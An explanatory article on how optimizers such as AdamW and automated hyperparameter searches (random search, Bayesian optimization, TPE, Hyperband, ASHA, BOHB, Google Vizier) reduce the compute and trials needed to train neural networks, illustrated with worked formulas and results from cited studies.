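# How much learned optimizers and automated hyperparameter tuning speed up model training

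## What is tuned in training, and what counts as a saving?

Training a neural network involves making many small corrections to a very large set of numbers. A formula called the optimizer turns each measurement of error into a correction. Before training begins, engineers also choose a few settings called hyperparameters, such as how large each correction should be. Automated hyperparameter tuning uses a search program to choose these settings. A learned optimizer replaces the hand-written formula with a small neural network trained to compute the corrections. Both methods aim to reduce the resources needed for training, but there are several ways to measure the saving.

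### One training step

Training adjusts the numbers in a network called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. In one training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model, computes the loss, works backward to compute the gradient, and uses the optimizer to update every parameter.

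For language models that optimizer has usually been AdamW, although rivals such as Muon have begun to take its place, as *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes. AdamW changes each parameter w as follows:

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels the gradient's scale. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has a steady gradient of 10, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move by about η. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks toward zero while v does not, and the parameter hardly moves.

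The last term is weight decay, with strength λ, which shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which keeps this decay separate from the gradient so that all weights shrink at the same rate. Earlier software added a penalty on large weights to the loss, so the optimizer also divided the penalty's gradient by √v, and weights with large gradients shrank less than the others.

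*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes one reason to shrink the weights during training. Weight matrices tend to grow even when growth does not lower the loss. A step of fixed size rotates a larger matrix by a smaller angle, so without weight decay, learning gradually slows.

### Settings that waste a run

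Engineers seldom hold η constant. A learning-rate schedule usually raises it from near zero over the first steps (the warmup, which prevents destructively large early updates) and then lowers it until the end. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, trained a 610-million-parameter model many times on the same amount of text, varying only the peak learning rate and the schedule. These are some of the final losses:

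| Peak learning rate | Cosine decay to 10% of peak | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0081 | diverged | 2.605 |
| 0.0040 | 2.604 | 2.571 |
| 0.0020 | 2.590 | 2.573 |
| 0.0010 | 2.598 | 2.590 |
| 0.00025 | 2.707 | 2.714 |

In the run marked "diverged", the loss became NaN (not a number) and the compute was wasted. A learning rate that is too low is harder to notice, because the run finishes and looks normal but produces a worse model than the same compute could have produced. The schedule also has to fit the planned length of the run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly hurt the model, because the learning rate had not come down far enough by the end.

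Batch size, the amount of text in each training step, can be too small or too large. In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained models of the same size on a fixed number of tokens with different batch sizes. The loss was 2.595 with batches of 63 sequences, 2.563 with 252 and 2.923 with 8,064. Larger batches need fewer steps and can use more chips at once, but past a certain point the extra text adds little information about the gradient. The usual approximation is D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit), where D is the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, D_min is the smallest number that could suffice, and B is the batch size. At the critical batch size, B_crit, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. The formula fails for very small batches because it predicts that they give the best results, while the measured loss gets worse again.

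Engineers also cannot tune these settings one at a time. The customary weight decay is 0.1, yet *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports best values between 0.5 and 1.0 for models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, while Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, settled on about 0.1 for AdamW. These results need not conflict, because each step applies decay through the product of the learning rate and the weight decay (ηλ). The total effect therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which in turn depends on the batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best λ grows in proportion to the batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the best rule for adjusting the settings also changes with batch size. At batches of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, scaling the learning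 rates with the square root of the batch size worked best, but at one and two million tokens it was better to leave the learning rates unchanged and raise the weight decay on the weight matrices.

Tuning hyperparameters jointly multiplies the number of combinations. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) lists six batch sizes, four learning rates and six weight decays, or 144 combinations. The experimenters started from the best configuration so far and tried its neighbors instead of running the full grid.

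### Counting compute

A training run made to test one choice of hyperparameters is a trial, and the full-size run that produces the model people will use is the final run. To compare their costs one needs an estimate of compute, the number of arithmetic operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard one. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the text passes forward through the model. The backward pass to find the gradient costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

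C ≈ 6 × N × D

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The estimate ignores some of the work of relating tokens to one another, but little is lost. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

A fixed budget C can pay for a big model and little text or a smaller model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best split, and fitted the loss with a formula:

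L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task.

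The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the three estimation methods in the original work gave 1.5, 1.7 and 4.1 trillion tokens. Still, the figure has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) refitted the formula with three different counts of the models' parameters, which disagreed by up to 15.2%, and got about 20 each time.

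The Chinchilla ratio expresses a run's training tokens as a multiple of this compute-optimal amount. Developers now often train far beyond a ratio of 1, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve to users. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which is a ratio of about 95. An optimizer that does well at a ratio of 1 has therefore been tested under conditions that few commercial runs share.

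### Where a saving can arise

Hyperparameter tuning keeps the AdamW formula and searches for better values of η, λ, the batch size and other settings. Changing the optimizer changes the formula, and usually involves tuning as well because a new formula needs its own settings. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimizer that keeps m but not v, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Copying AdamW's settings would have made Lion look worse than it is.

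Either kind of work can save three different things:

- **Trials.** A better search finds good settings after fewer test runs. This lowers the tuning cost, the compute spent before the final run.
- **The final run.** Better settings or a better optimizer reach the same loss with less training.
- **Staff hours.** Engineers spend less time choosing settings, launching trials and reading loss curves, even if the compute bill stays the same.

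The usual measure for the final run is the speedup, s, which is the resources the baseline needs to reach a given loss divided by the resources the new method needs to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues measure those resources in tokens. They fit a curve to AdamW's final loss at several amounts of data, then use it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new method's loss. If AdamW needs 130 billion tokens and the new method needs 100 billion, s is 1.3.

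The speedup also depends on whether it is counted in steps or hours. If the rival has a 1.3x speedup in steps but each step takes 10% longer, its speedup in hours is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18.

The baseline matters just as much. Bergsma and colleagues report in *Straight to Zero* that decaying the learning rate linearly to zero reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter than decaying it to 10% of its peak did after 200, a 60% compute saving from changing only the schedule. But both runs used a peak learning rate carried over from a smaller model, which suited decay to 10% poorly in long runs. On a 111-million-parameter model at 200 tokens per parameter, decay to zero gave a 2.8% lower loss than decay to 10% at the carried-over rate, but only 1.6% lower when each schedule used its own best rate. Decay to zero probably does save compute, but 60% seems too high.

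Tuning cost and speedup combine in one formula. Let F be the compute of the final run under default settings and K the tuning cost. The total is

T = K + F/s

In an invented case with F = 100 and K = 7, s = 1.3 gives a total of 7 + 76.9 = 83.9, a saving of about 16%. At s = 1.1 the total is 7 + 90.9 = 97.9, because tuning uses 7 of the 9.1 units it saves in the final run. Tuning lowers the total only if K is below F(1 − 1/s), which is 23.1 units in the first case and 9.1 in the second. A team that reuses the same settings for several final runs can spread K over all of them. T does not include staff hours, so a tool that saves them can be worth having even if it leaves T unchanged.

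By the compute estimate, a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, uses a hundredth of the final run's compute, so 7 units are enough for seven such trials. Testing the full grid of 144 combinations at that size would take 144 units, more than the 100 units of the final run. With a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the tokens, 7 units are enough for 700 trials, but the best settings must then still work well in a model 100 times larger.

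### Why a small difference in loss is a large difference in compute

The losses in the table above differ by a few percent at most, but these small differences correspond to large differences in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as C^−0.05 when compute, C, is used efficiently. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain that, for small changes, the percentage change in compute is approximately the percentage change in loss divided by the exponent, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to 2%/0.05 = 40% of compute. In an exact calculation, lowering the loss by 2% takes about 50% more compute, and accepting a loss 2% higher saves about 33%.

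By this conversion, the difference in loss between the best and worst learning rates in the table's right-hand column (2.571 and 2.714) corresponds to nearly a factor of three in compute. The 0.7% difference between the two schedules' best losses corresponds to about 15%. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW on a small model, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That reduction of about 1% corresponds to about a fifth of the compute.

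The same arithmetic makes speedups easy to get wrong. If careless tuning leaves the baseline's loss half a percent too high, a new method that is no faster than a well-tuned baseline will appear to save about 10% of compute, a speedup of 1.1.

The exponent is smaller for the largest models because their loss is closer to its minimum, which is 1.69 in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The formula implies an exponent of about 0.06, close to the usual figure, for a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but about 0.02 for Chinchilla. At that exponent, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to more than a doubling of compute.

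## How do Bayesian and bandit searches find good settings in fewer trials?

A search program repeatedly picks hyperparameter values, runs a trial with them and records the loss. Some methods reduce the compute needed for tuning by picking better values, and others by stopping unpromising trials early.

### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter, so the number of trials multiplies with each added hyperparameter. Adding five warmup lengths to the earlier grid of 144 combinations would raise the total to 720. Random search instead draws each value independently from a chosen range, for as many trials as the budget allows.

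*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) explained why random search usually beats grid search. Suppose an engineer can run nine trials to tune two hyperparameters, and only the learning rate affects the result much. A three-by-three grid tests just three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different ones.

"Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization" compared random search with grid search on small image classifiers with seven hyperparameters and at most 10,000 training images. Eight random trials matched or beat grid searches that used about 100 trials on average. The paper then fitted a statistical model to see which hyperparameters had affected accuracy. On any one data set, only one to four of the seven had. The learning rate always mattered, but the others varied. For example, the number of hidden units mattered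 on one data set and the penalty on large weights on another. An engineer therefore could not have known in advance which hyperparameters to leave out of the grid, and even a grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters would take 256 trials.

If a fraction q of the search range gives good results, the chance that at least one of T random trials lands in that fraction is 1 − (1 − q)^T. For q = 5%, 60 trials give a 95% chance. For q = 1%, reaching the same chance takes about 300 trials. The number of hyperparameters affects this chance only through q, which usually shrinks when hyperparameters that matter are added. When Bergstra and Bengio also searched over ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grid consistently. They also searched over 32 hyperparameters of deep belief networks, an early type of deep network, and there random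 search did worse on two of seven data sets than an expert combining manual and grid search.

Random search also doesn't use the results of earlier trials. If 20 trials with high learning rates have all diverged, the next trial is still as likely to use a high learning rate as the first was.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to choose the next trial. As Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes it, the procedure has four steps:

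1. Run a few trials, often with random settings.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the loss of every untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Score the untried settings by how much a trial there is likely to help, and run the one with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

The model is usually a Gaussian process. It treats the losses at different settings as correlated normal variables, with the strongest correlations between settings that lie close together. Measuring the loss at one setting therefore changes the predictions for its neighbors. After a single trial with loss y, and ignoring noise, the prediction for another setting has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

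μ = μ₀ + ρ(y − μ₀)

σ = σ₀√(1 − ρ²)

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation assumed before any trial, and ρ is the correlation between the two settings. Suppose μ₀ = 2.70, σ₀ = 0.10 and the first trial gives a loss of 2.60. For a nearby setting with ρ = 0.9, the model predicts 2.61 with an uncertainty of 0.04. For a distant setting with ρ = 0.1, it predicts 2.69, and the uncertainty stays at about 0.10. With many trials, a matrix version of the same formulas combines all the results.

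The most common score is expected improvement. A trial improves on the best loss so far, f*, by f* minus its own loss, or by zero if its loss is higher. Averaging that improvement over the predicted normal distribution gives

EI = (f* − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (f* − μ)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In an invented case with f* = 2.60, the program might compare these two settings:

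| Setting | Predicted loss μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance of beating 2.60 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.59 | 0.01 | 84% | 0.0108 |
| B | 2.62 | 0.06 | 37% | 0.0153 |

Setting A will probably beat the best loss so far, but only by a little. Setting B probably won't, but it could improve on that loss by much more, so the program runs B. If B's loss turns out to be 2.66, almost no uncertainty about B remains, and A becomes the better choice.

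Frazier considers Bayesian optimization best suited to fewer than 20 hyperparameters and at most a few hundred trials. One reason is that the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials. The method dates from the 1960s and 1970s, but machine learning researchers' interest in it surged after *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) applied it to neural networks. The paper reported 15.0% error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that had 18% error with the best expert-chosen settings. However, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Hyperband* that they could not reproduce the 15.0%, even after the 2012 paper's authors sent them the settings.

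### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

A basic Gaussian process suits continuous values such as a learning rate but is awkward for choices such as the number of layers, especially when one choice determines whether another exists. For example, a network with two layers has no third layer to set a size for. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) for such cases.

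A Gaussian process predicts the loss from the settings, while TPE estimates which settings are typical of good trials. TPE splits the past trials by loss into, for example, the best 15% and the rest. With 40 trials, that makes groups of six and 34. For each group, it builds a probability density by placing a small bell curve on every value tried and averaging the curves. The next trial uses the candidate with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), where l(x) is the density for the good group and g(x) is the density for the rest. If learning rates near 0.002 are three times as dense among the good trials as among the rest, and those near 0.001 only twice as dense, TPE ranks 0.002 higher. Under TPE's model, the candidate with the highest ratio also has the highest expected improvement.

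Bergstra and colleagues tested both methods on the two data sets where random search had struggled most with deep belief networks. Each automated search had up to 200 trials of at most an hour each, and took about a day on five GPUs. These were the test errors of the best models:

| Search method | Shapes (two classes) | Rotated digits (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14.1% | 44.6% |
| Gaussian process | 16.7% | 47.1% |
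| Manual, by experts | 18.6% | 47.4% |
| Random | 19.0% | 50.5% |

The experts had used 82 trials on the first data set and 27 on the second. The automated methods took about 80 to match them, so they needed more trials than the experts on the second data set, but they eventually found better settings and spared the experts the work.

A larger comparison with random search came from a black-box optimization challenge at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. The entrants' programs tuned small standard models in 16 rounds of eight parallel trials. The best Bayesian entries were more than 100 times as efficient as random search, measured by the number of trials. Small models suit such contests because every trial can run to the end.

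Running trials in parallel weakens Bayesian methods, because the program must choose new settings before earlier trials have finished. When using a Gaussian process, Bergstra and colleagues temporarily recorded an average loss for each unfinished trial. The search finished sooner, but each choice was based on fewer real results. With hundreds of machines, the program would have to make its first several hundred choices without any results.

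### Stopping bad trials early

Bandit methods instead save compute on each trial. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing many slot machines must decide which ones to put more coins into. In hyperparameter tuning, each machine is a choice of hyperparameters and each coin is a little more training.

The basic bandit method is successive halving. It trains many settings briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer and repeats. Despite the name, programs often keep a third instead of a half. With 81 settings and a full run of 81 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the search has five stages, or rungs:

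| Rung | Settings | Epochs for each | Epochs in total | Added epochs if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Sum | | | 405 | 297 |

Training all 81 settings to the end would take 6,561 epochs instead of 405, about 16 times as many. The last column shows the epochs needed if the program saves each model and continues from where it stopped. A setting that has trained for one epoch then needs only two more to reach three, and the total falls to 297 epochs, or 3.7 full runs.

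Resuming paused trials has a drawback when the learning rate falls during training. A trial that pauses after one epoch of a full-length schedule still has a learning rate near its peak, so the program compares trials before the decay that lowers the loss at the end. Restarting each trial with a schedule fitted to its rung avoids this problem but takes the full 405 epochs.

### What Hyperband, ASHA and BOHB repair

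Successive halving requires the user to choose the number of settings in advance. With a fixed budget, starting with many settings leaves little training for each, so the first cut may remove good settings that improve slowly at first. Starting with fewer allows more training for each, but there may be no good setting among them.

Hyperband handles this by running successive halving several times, varying how many settings it starts with and how long it first trains each one. In an example from Li and colleagues, where a full run is 81 epochs, the first run of successive halving starts with 81 settings trained for 1 epoch each. The next three start with 27 settings for 3 epochs, 9 for 9 and 6 for 27. The last trains 5 settings for the full 81 epochs, which is ordinary random search. In total, Hyperband tests 128 settings in 1,701 epochs, the equivalent of 21 full runs. This is several times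 as many epochs as the best starting point would use alone, but the user does not need to know which one is best.

The Hyperband paper tested the method by tuning eight hyperparameters of a small image network on three data sets. Each search had a budget equal to 50 full runs, measured in total training iterations regardless of the number of machines. Hyperband found good settings over 20 times faster than random search. On CIFAR-10 it was also over ten times faster than the Bayesian methods. On a larger set of house-number images, however, a Bayesian program with its own early-stopping rule did better than Hyperband. Across the three data sets, none of the Bayesian methods without early stopping consistently beat random search given twice the budget. On two of the three, the version of Hyperband that started with the most settings and cut earliest did much better than full Hyperband, which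 uses part of its budget on versions that cut later.

Successive halving and Hyperband waste time when many machines share the work, because every trial on a rung must finish before the program can select which to continue. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two workers (machines or GPUs that each run one trial at a time). If one gets a slow trial, the other sits idle until that trial ends.

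Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, removed the wait with asynchronous successive halving (ASHA). Whenever a worker becomes free, the program looks for a setting that is currently in the top fraction of its rung and has not yet moved up. The worker trains that setting further, or starts a new random one if there is none. Some settings move up too soon because better ones finish later, but the number of such mistakes on the first rung grows only with about the square root of the number of trials, so around 100 out of 10,000 settings would move up wrongly.

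Using ASHA, Li and colleagues found a good setting for a small CIFAR-10 network in about 40 minutes with 25 workers, compared with nearly 400 minutes with one, so 25 times as many machines made the search about ten times as fast. A harder search went from about 700 minutes to under 25, a speedup at least proportional to the number of workers. Full training runs in that search took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27, and ASHA clearly beat methods that wait for slow trials. On the easier task, it was 1.5 times as fast as those methods.

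The paper's largest test of ASHA used 500 workers to tune an LSTM, an older type of language model. ASHA was about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, at reaching a test perplexity (the exponential of the loss) below 80. But two problems weakened Vizier in this comparison. It ran without early stopping because of a bug, and some settings gave perplexities hundreds of times higher than normal, which distorted its statistical model.

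Hyperband and ASHA still pick settings at random. BOHB (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) combines Bayesian optimization with Hyperband. It keeps Hyperband's schedule of short and long trials but chooses most settings with a version of TPE. BOHB fits its model to results from the longest trial length with enough data, so misleading results from short trials lose influence as the search goes on. It also picks a fixed share of settings at random, which limits the damage if the model is wrong.

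In tests on small networks with six hyperparameters, Hyperband was about three times as fast as random search at first, and BOHB reached Hyperband's final result 100 times faster than Hyperband did. These tests used a statistical model to predict training results instead of training the networks, which made it practical to repeat them many times. On one such benchmark, BOHB was about 15 times as fast with 32 workers as with one.

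Falkner and colleagues also tuned four hyperparameters of a real CIFAR-10 network with 8.5 million parameters. The search ran on 19 workers with two GPUs each, used 33 GPU-days and reached a test error of 2.78%. One full run took about seven hours on two GPUs, so the search used about as much compute as 57 full runs.

BOHB did less well in the ASHA experiments. With 25 workers and two and a half hours, it found a slightly better final setting on the easier task, but on the harder one it did worse than successive halving with random settings. It tended to pick networks that were slow to train, so fewer trials finished. The two sets of results are consistent if BOHB's model needs a long search to become useful. In a short search on many machines, starting more random trials may help more than choosing each one carefully.

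### Searching for language-model settings

Most recent work in this line tunes the hyperparameters of fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this requires by freezing the model's weights and training small added matrices. Its own hyperparameters include the rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, and a factor that scales their effect.

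Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search*, searched over 45,000 combinations of five LoRA hyperparameters with only 30 trials. Their method describes each combination in words, including advice on how the hyperparameters interact, and a language model converts the description into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process then works with these numbers instead of the raw settings. With LLaMA2-7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters, they compared several methods on two mathematics tests and two programming tests:

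| Search method | GSM8K (math) | MATH | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 59.1% | 10.5% | 23.2% | 36.8% |
| Standard Bayesian optimization | 57.3% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 35.2% |
| Language-guided version | 62.9% | 12.9% | 30.5% | 42.6% |

Standard Bayesian optimization did worse than random search on three of the four tests. Thirty trials provide little data for learning how five hyperparameters interact, and without the added guidance the search hardly varied the learning rate. The table also shows that most of the gain on GSM8K came from searching at all. Settings from earlier work scored 41.5%, and random search accounts for nearly 18 of the 21 points gained over that score.

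In *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) tuned the training data mixture and the LoRA settings together, 19 values in total. They had 50,000 training steps for fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, and a full run took 1,000. They first used 30,000 steps on 30 full runs with widely spread settings. They then trained a small neural network on these runs to predict the score after 1,000 steps from the settings and the scores during the first 100. They used the remaining 20,000 steps for 200 trials of 100 steps each, with the network's prediction in place of the final score. Ordinary Bayesian optimization could have run only 50 trials in the same number of steps.

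The split between the two stages matters. Ten full runs would leave enough steps for 400 short trials but give poor predictions, while 40 full runs would improve the predictions but leave enough steps for only 100 short trials. In tests, 30 full runs worked best, close to the 25 to 35 that the theory behind the method suggested. On six language tasks, the method beat both ordinary Bayesian optimization and versions that mix short and long trials in a single Gaussian process.

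On GSM8K it reached 86.0%, compared with 75.2% for the best combination of separate methods for choosing data and settings. Part of that gap arose because the separate methods could not use benchmark scores to guide their choices.

### Do early results predict the final ranking?

All the methods that stop trials early assume that a setting's early results help predict its final rank. Li and colleagues show that the early ranking of two settings must be correct if each early loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final losses. In the runs by Bergsma and colleagues with linear decay to zero, the two best peak learning rates, 0.0040 and 0.0020, ended with losses only 0.002 apart. Half of that gap is 0.001, so the guarantee would apply only at the very end of training. For learning rates of 0.0020 and 0.00025, half the gap is much larger, at 0.07. The condition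 is stricter than necessary, because the losses of different trials tend to fall together, but it shows why early stopping is better at removing bad settings than at choosing among good ones.

Baek and colleagues measured the relation directly for LoRA by comparing fine-tuning on random parts of the data with fine-tuning on all of it. These are the correlations between the two scores:

| Share of data | Mathematics | Code |
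|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Scores from training on a tenth of the data are a useful guide to scores from training on all of it, and take about a tenth of the compute. But the two sets of scores can correlate strongly simply because bad settings do badly in both, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the smaller runs can identify the best of the top few settings.

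Early results can sometimes be misleading. Freeze-thaw methods pause a trial, extrapolate its learning curve and resume the most promising trials. They assume that performance keeps improving with training, but Chen and colleagues found that a poor data mixture can make a language model's scores fall as fine-tuning continues. A high learning rate can also keep the loss high until the schedule lowers the rate, so stopping trials early may favor a lower rate that would end with a higher loss. The ranking of different optimizers by loss can also change late in training.

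BOHB relies on short trials. When those trials are misleading, it may converge more slowly than standard Bayesian optimization, which does not use them, according to *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020). Falkner and colleagues saw this in an artificial problem with 64 dimensions, where noise made the short trials uninformative and TPE with full trials overtook BOHB.

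### Why the largest models rule out full-size trials

The searches above were practical because one full run took little compute. Baek and colleagues finished their whole search in 24 hours. But the searches required many runs' worth of training. Each Hyperband experiment used the equivalent of 50 full runs, as did the fine-tuning search by Chen and colleagues, and the search for BOHB's image network used about 57. Even a single round of successive halving with 81 settings takes the equivalent of 3.7 full runs if every trial resumes where it stopped.

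The break-even limit on tuning compute, F(1 − 1/s), is always less than F, the compute used by the final run. A search that uses at least as much compute as one full run therefore cannot save compute overall when there is only one final run, however good the settings it finds. It can still be worthwhile if the aim is to train a better model.

Time is another obstacle. Bayesian optimization works best when each trial finishes before the next begins. If a final run takes two months, 30 full-size trials in sequence would take five years. Running them all at once would take 30 times as many chips, and no trial's results could be used to choose the settings for another.

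At a speedup of 1.3, the search can use at most 23% of the final run's compute, so thirty trials could use about 0.8% each. That is enough to train a model with about an eleventh of the parameters on an eleventh of the tokens, but the settings must also work on the large model. Baek and colleagues found that LoRA settings tuned on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked at least as well on the 14-billion-parameter version as settings tuned on that version itself. Settings tuned on Qwen2.5-7B transferred poorly to LLaMA2-7B, which belongs to a different model family. It scored 32.7% on GSM8K with those settings, compared with 62.9% with its own.

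## What did Google Vizier do for the teams that used it?

Google Vizier is a tuning service that teams across Google share. It uses the Bayesian and early-stopping methods described above. Google runs the search program centrally, stores the results and handles failures, so a team needs to supply only the code that runs its trials. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes the system after it had become the company's standard tool for choosing hyperparameters.

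### How a study runs

A tuning job in Vizier is called a study. The engineer lists the hyperparameters, the allowed values of each, and the result to optimize, such as the loss on text held out from training. The team's own workers then run the trials. Each worker repeats three steps:

1. It asks Vizier for a trial and receives a set of hyperparameter values.
2. It trains a model with those values and can send Vizier the loss at intervals along the way.
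3. It reports the final result, which Vizier stores and uses when choosing later trials.

Every worker has a fixed name. If a worker crashes and restarts under the same name, Vizier gives it the same trial again, and it can continue from its last saved model. A Vizier machine that is choosing trials for a study holds a temporary lock on that study. If the machine fails, the lock expires and another machine takes over. Some trials fail because of their settings, as when a high learning rate makes the loss diverge. The worker marks such a trial as infeasible, and Vizier gives it a bad score so that later trials avoid similar settings.

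*Open Source Vizier* (Song, Perel and colleagues, 2022) compares services with two other kinds of tuning software. A library such as HyperOpt provides the search algorithm but leaves engineers to run trials in parallel and recover from errors. A framework such as Ax also runs the training code, so engineers often have to configure it to start, stop and allocate resources for that code. A service such as Vizier only exchanges settings and results with the training code, which can therefore be in any programming language, and a trial can take seconds or weeks. Someone has to maintain a server, but at Google one team does this for everyone and can improve the search algorithm without any change to users' code.

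Google also sells a cloud version to outside customers, and in 2022 it released an open-source version that anyone can host. The first release left out Google's default search algorithm for proprietary and legal reasons. In *Open Source Vizier*, Song and Lee (2023) announced an open algorithm based on the default one.

### How Vizier chooses the next trial

In 2017, Vizier's default for studies with fewer than a thousand trials was a Gaussian process with expected improvement. For studies with tens of thousands of trials, too many for a Gaussian process, Google recommended its own local search method. Because Vizier stores every result, it can switch algorithms during a study.

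By the time Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm*, published the details, the default had changed from expected improvement to a confidence bound. When the goal is a low loss, this means running the setting with the lowest value of

μ − 1.8σ

where μ is the predicted loss and σ its uncertainty. In the earlier example, setting A scores 2.59 − 0.018 = 2.572 and setting B scores 2.62 − 0.108 = 2.512, so Vizier would also run B. The factor of 1.8 is fairly large, which favors uncertain settings. The most uncertain ones lie in the corners of the search range, where every hyperparameter is at an extreme. Vizier therefore keeps early trials close to previous ones, at first within a fifth of each hyperparameter's range, and gradually relaxes the limit.

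The algorithm also rescales results before fitting the model, compressing those worse than the median, so that one very bad trial has little effect on predictions for good settings. Such outliers had hurt Vizier's performance in the comparison with ASHA.

When trials run in parallel, Vizier includes the unfinished ones in its uncertainty calculation but not in its prediction of the loss. If a worker requests a trial before any new result has arrived, Vizier usually picks the most uncertain setting in the region that looks promising. This keeps it from suggesting nearly the same trial twice.

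The published tests of these algorithms mostly use mathematical functions that are quick to compute and have known best values. Golovin and colleagues tested four algorithms on eight such functions with 4 to 64 variables, repeating each search 100 times. They measured the gap between the best value found and the true optimum, as a fraction of random search's gap. They concluded that random search with twice as many trials can compete with Bayesian methods only when there are many variables, for example over 16. The Hyperband experiments had found it competitive with only eight hyperparameters. Both results may be right, because real training is noisier than a mathematical function, so a statistical model learns less from each trial.

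The 2024 tests compared Vizier with six other tuning programs by how many trials each needed to reach the same result. Each program used its default settings in searches of 100 trials. On 20 continuous variables Vizier was competitive, although a program called HEBO was often a strong rival late in the search. Vizier's advantage was larger with more variables, or when some variables were choices between categories. These tests show that Vizier searches reliably, but not how much compute it saves when the trials are training runs.

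### Shorter trials

One of Vizier's two early-stopping rules uses a Gaussian process to predict a trial's final result from its learning curve so far and the curves of completed trials. If the trial is very unlikely to beat the best result so far, Vizier recommends stopping it. In the 2017 paper, Golovin and colleagues report that tuning deep neural networks with this rule took about 50% fewer CPU-hours than tuning without it and reached about the same quality.

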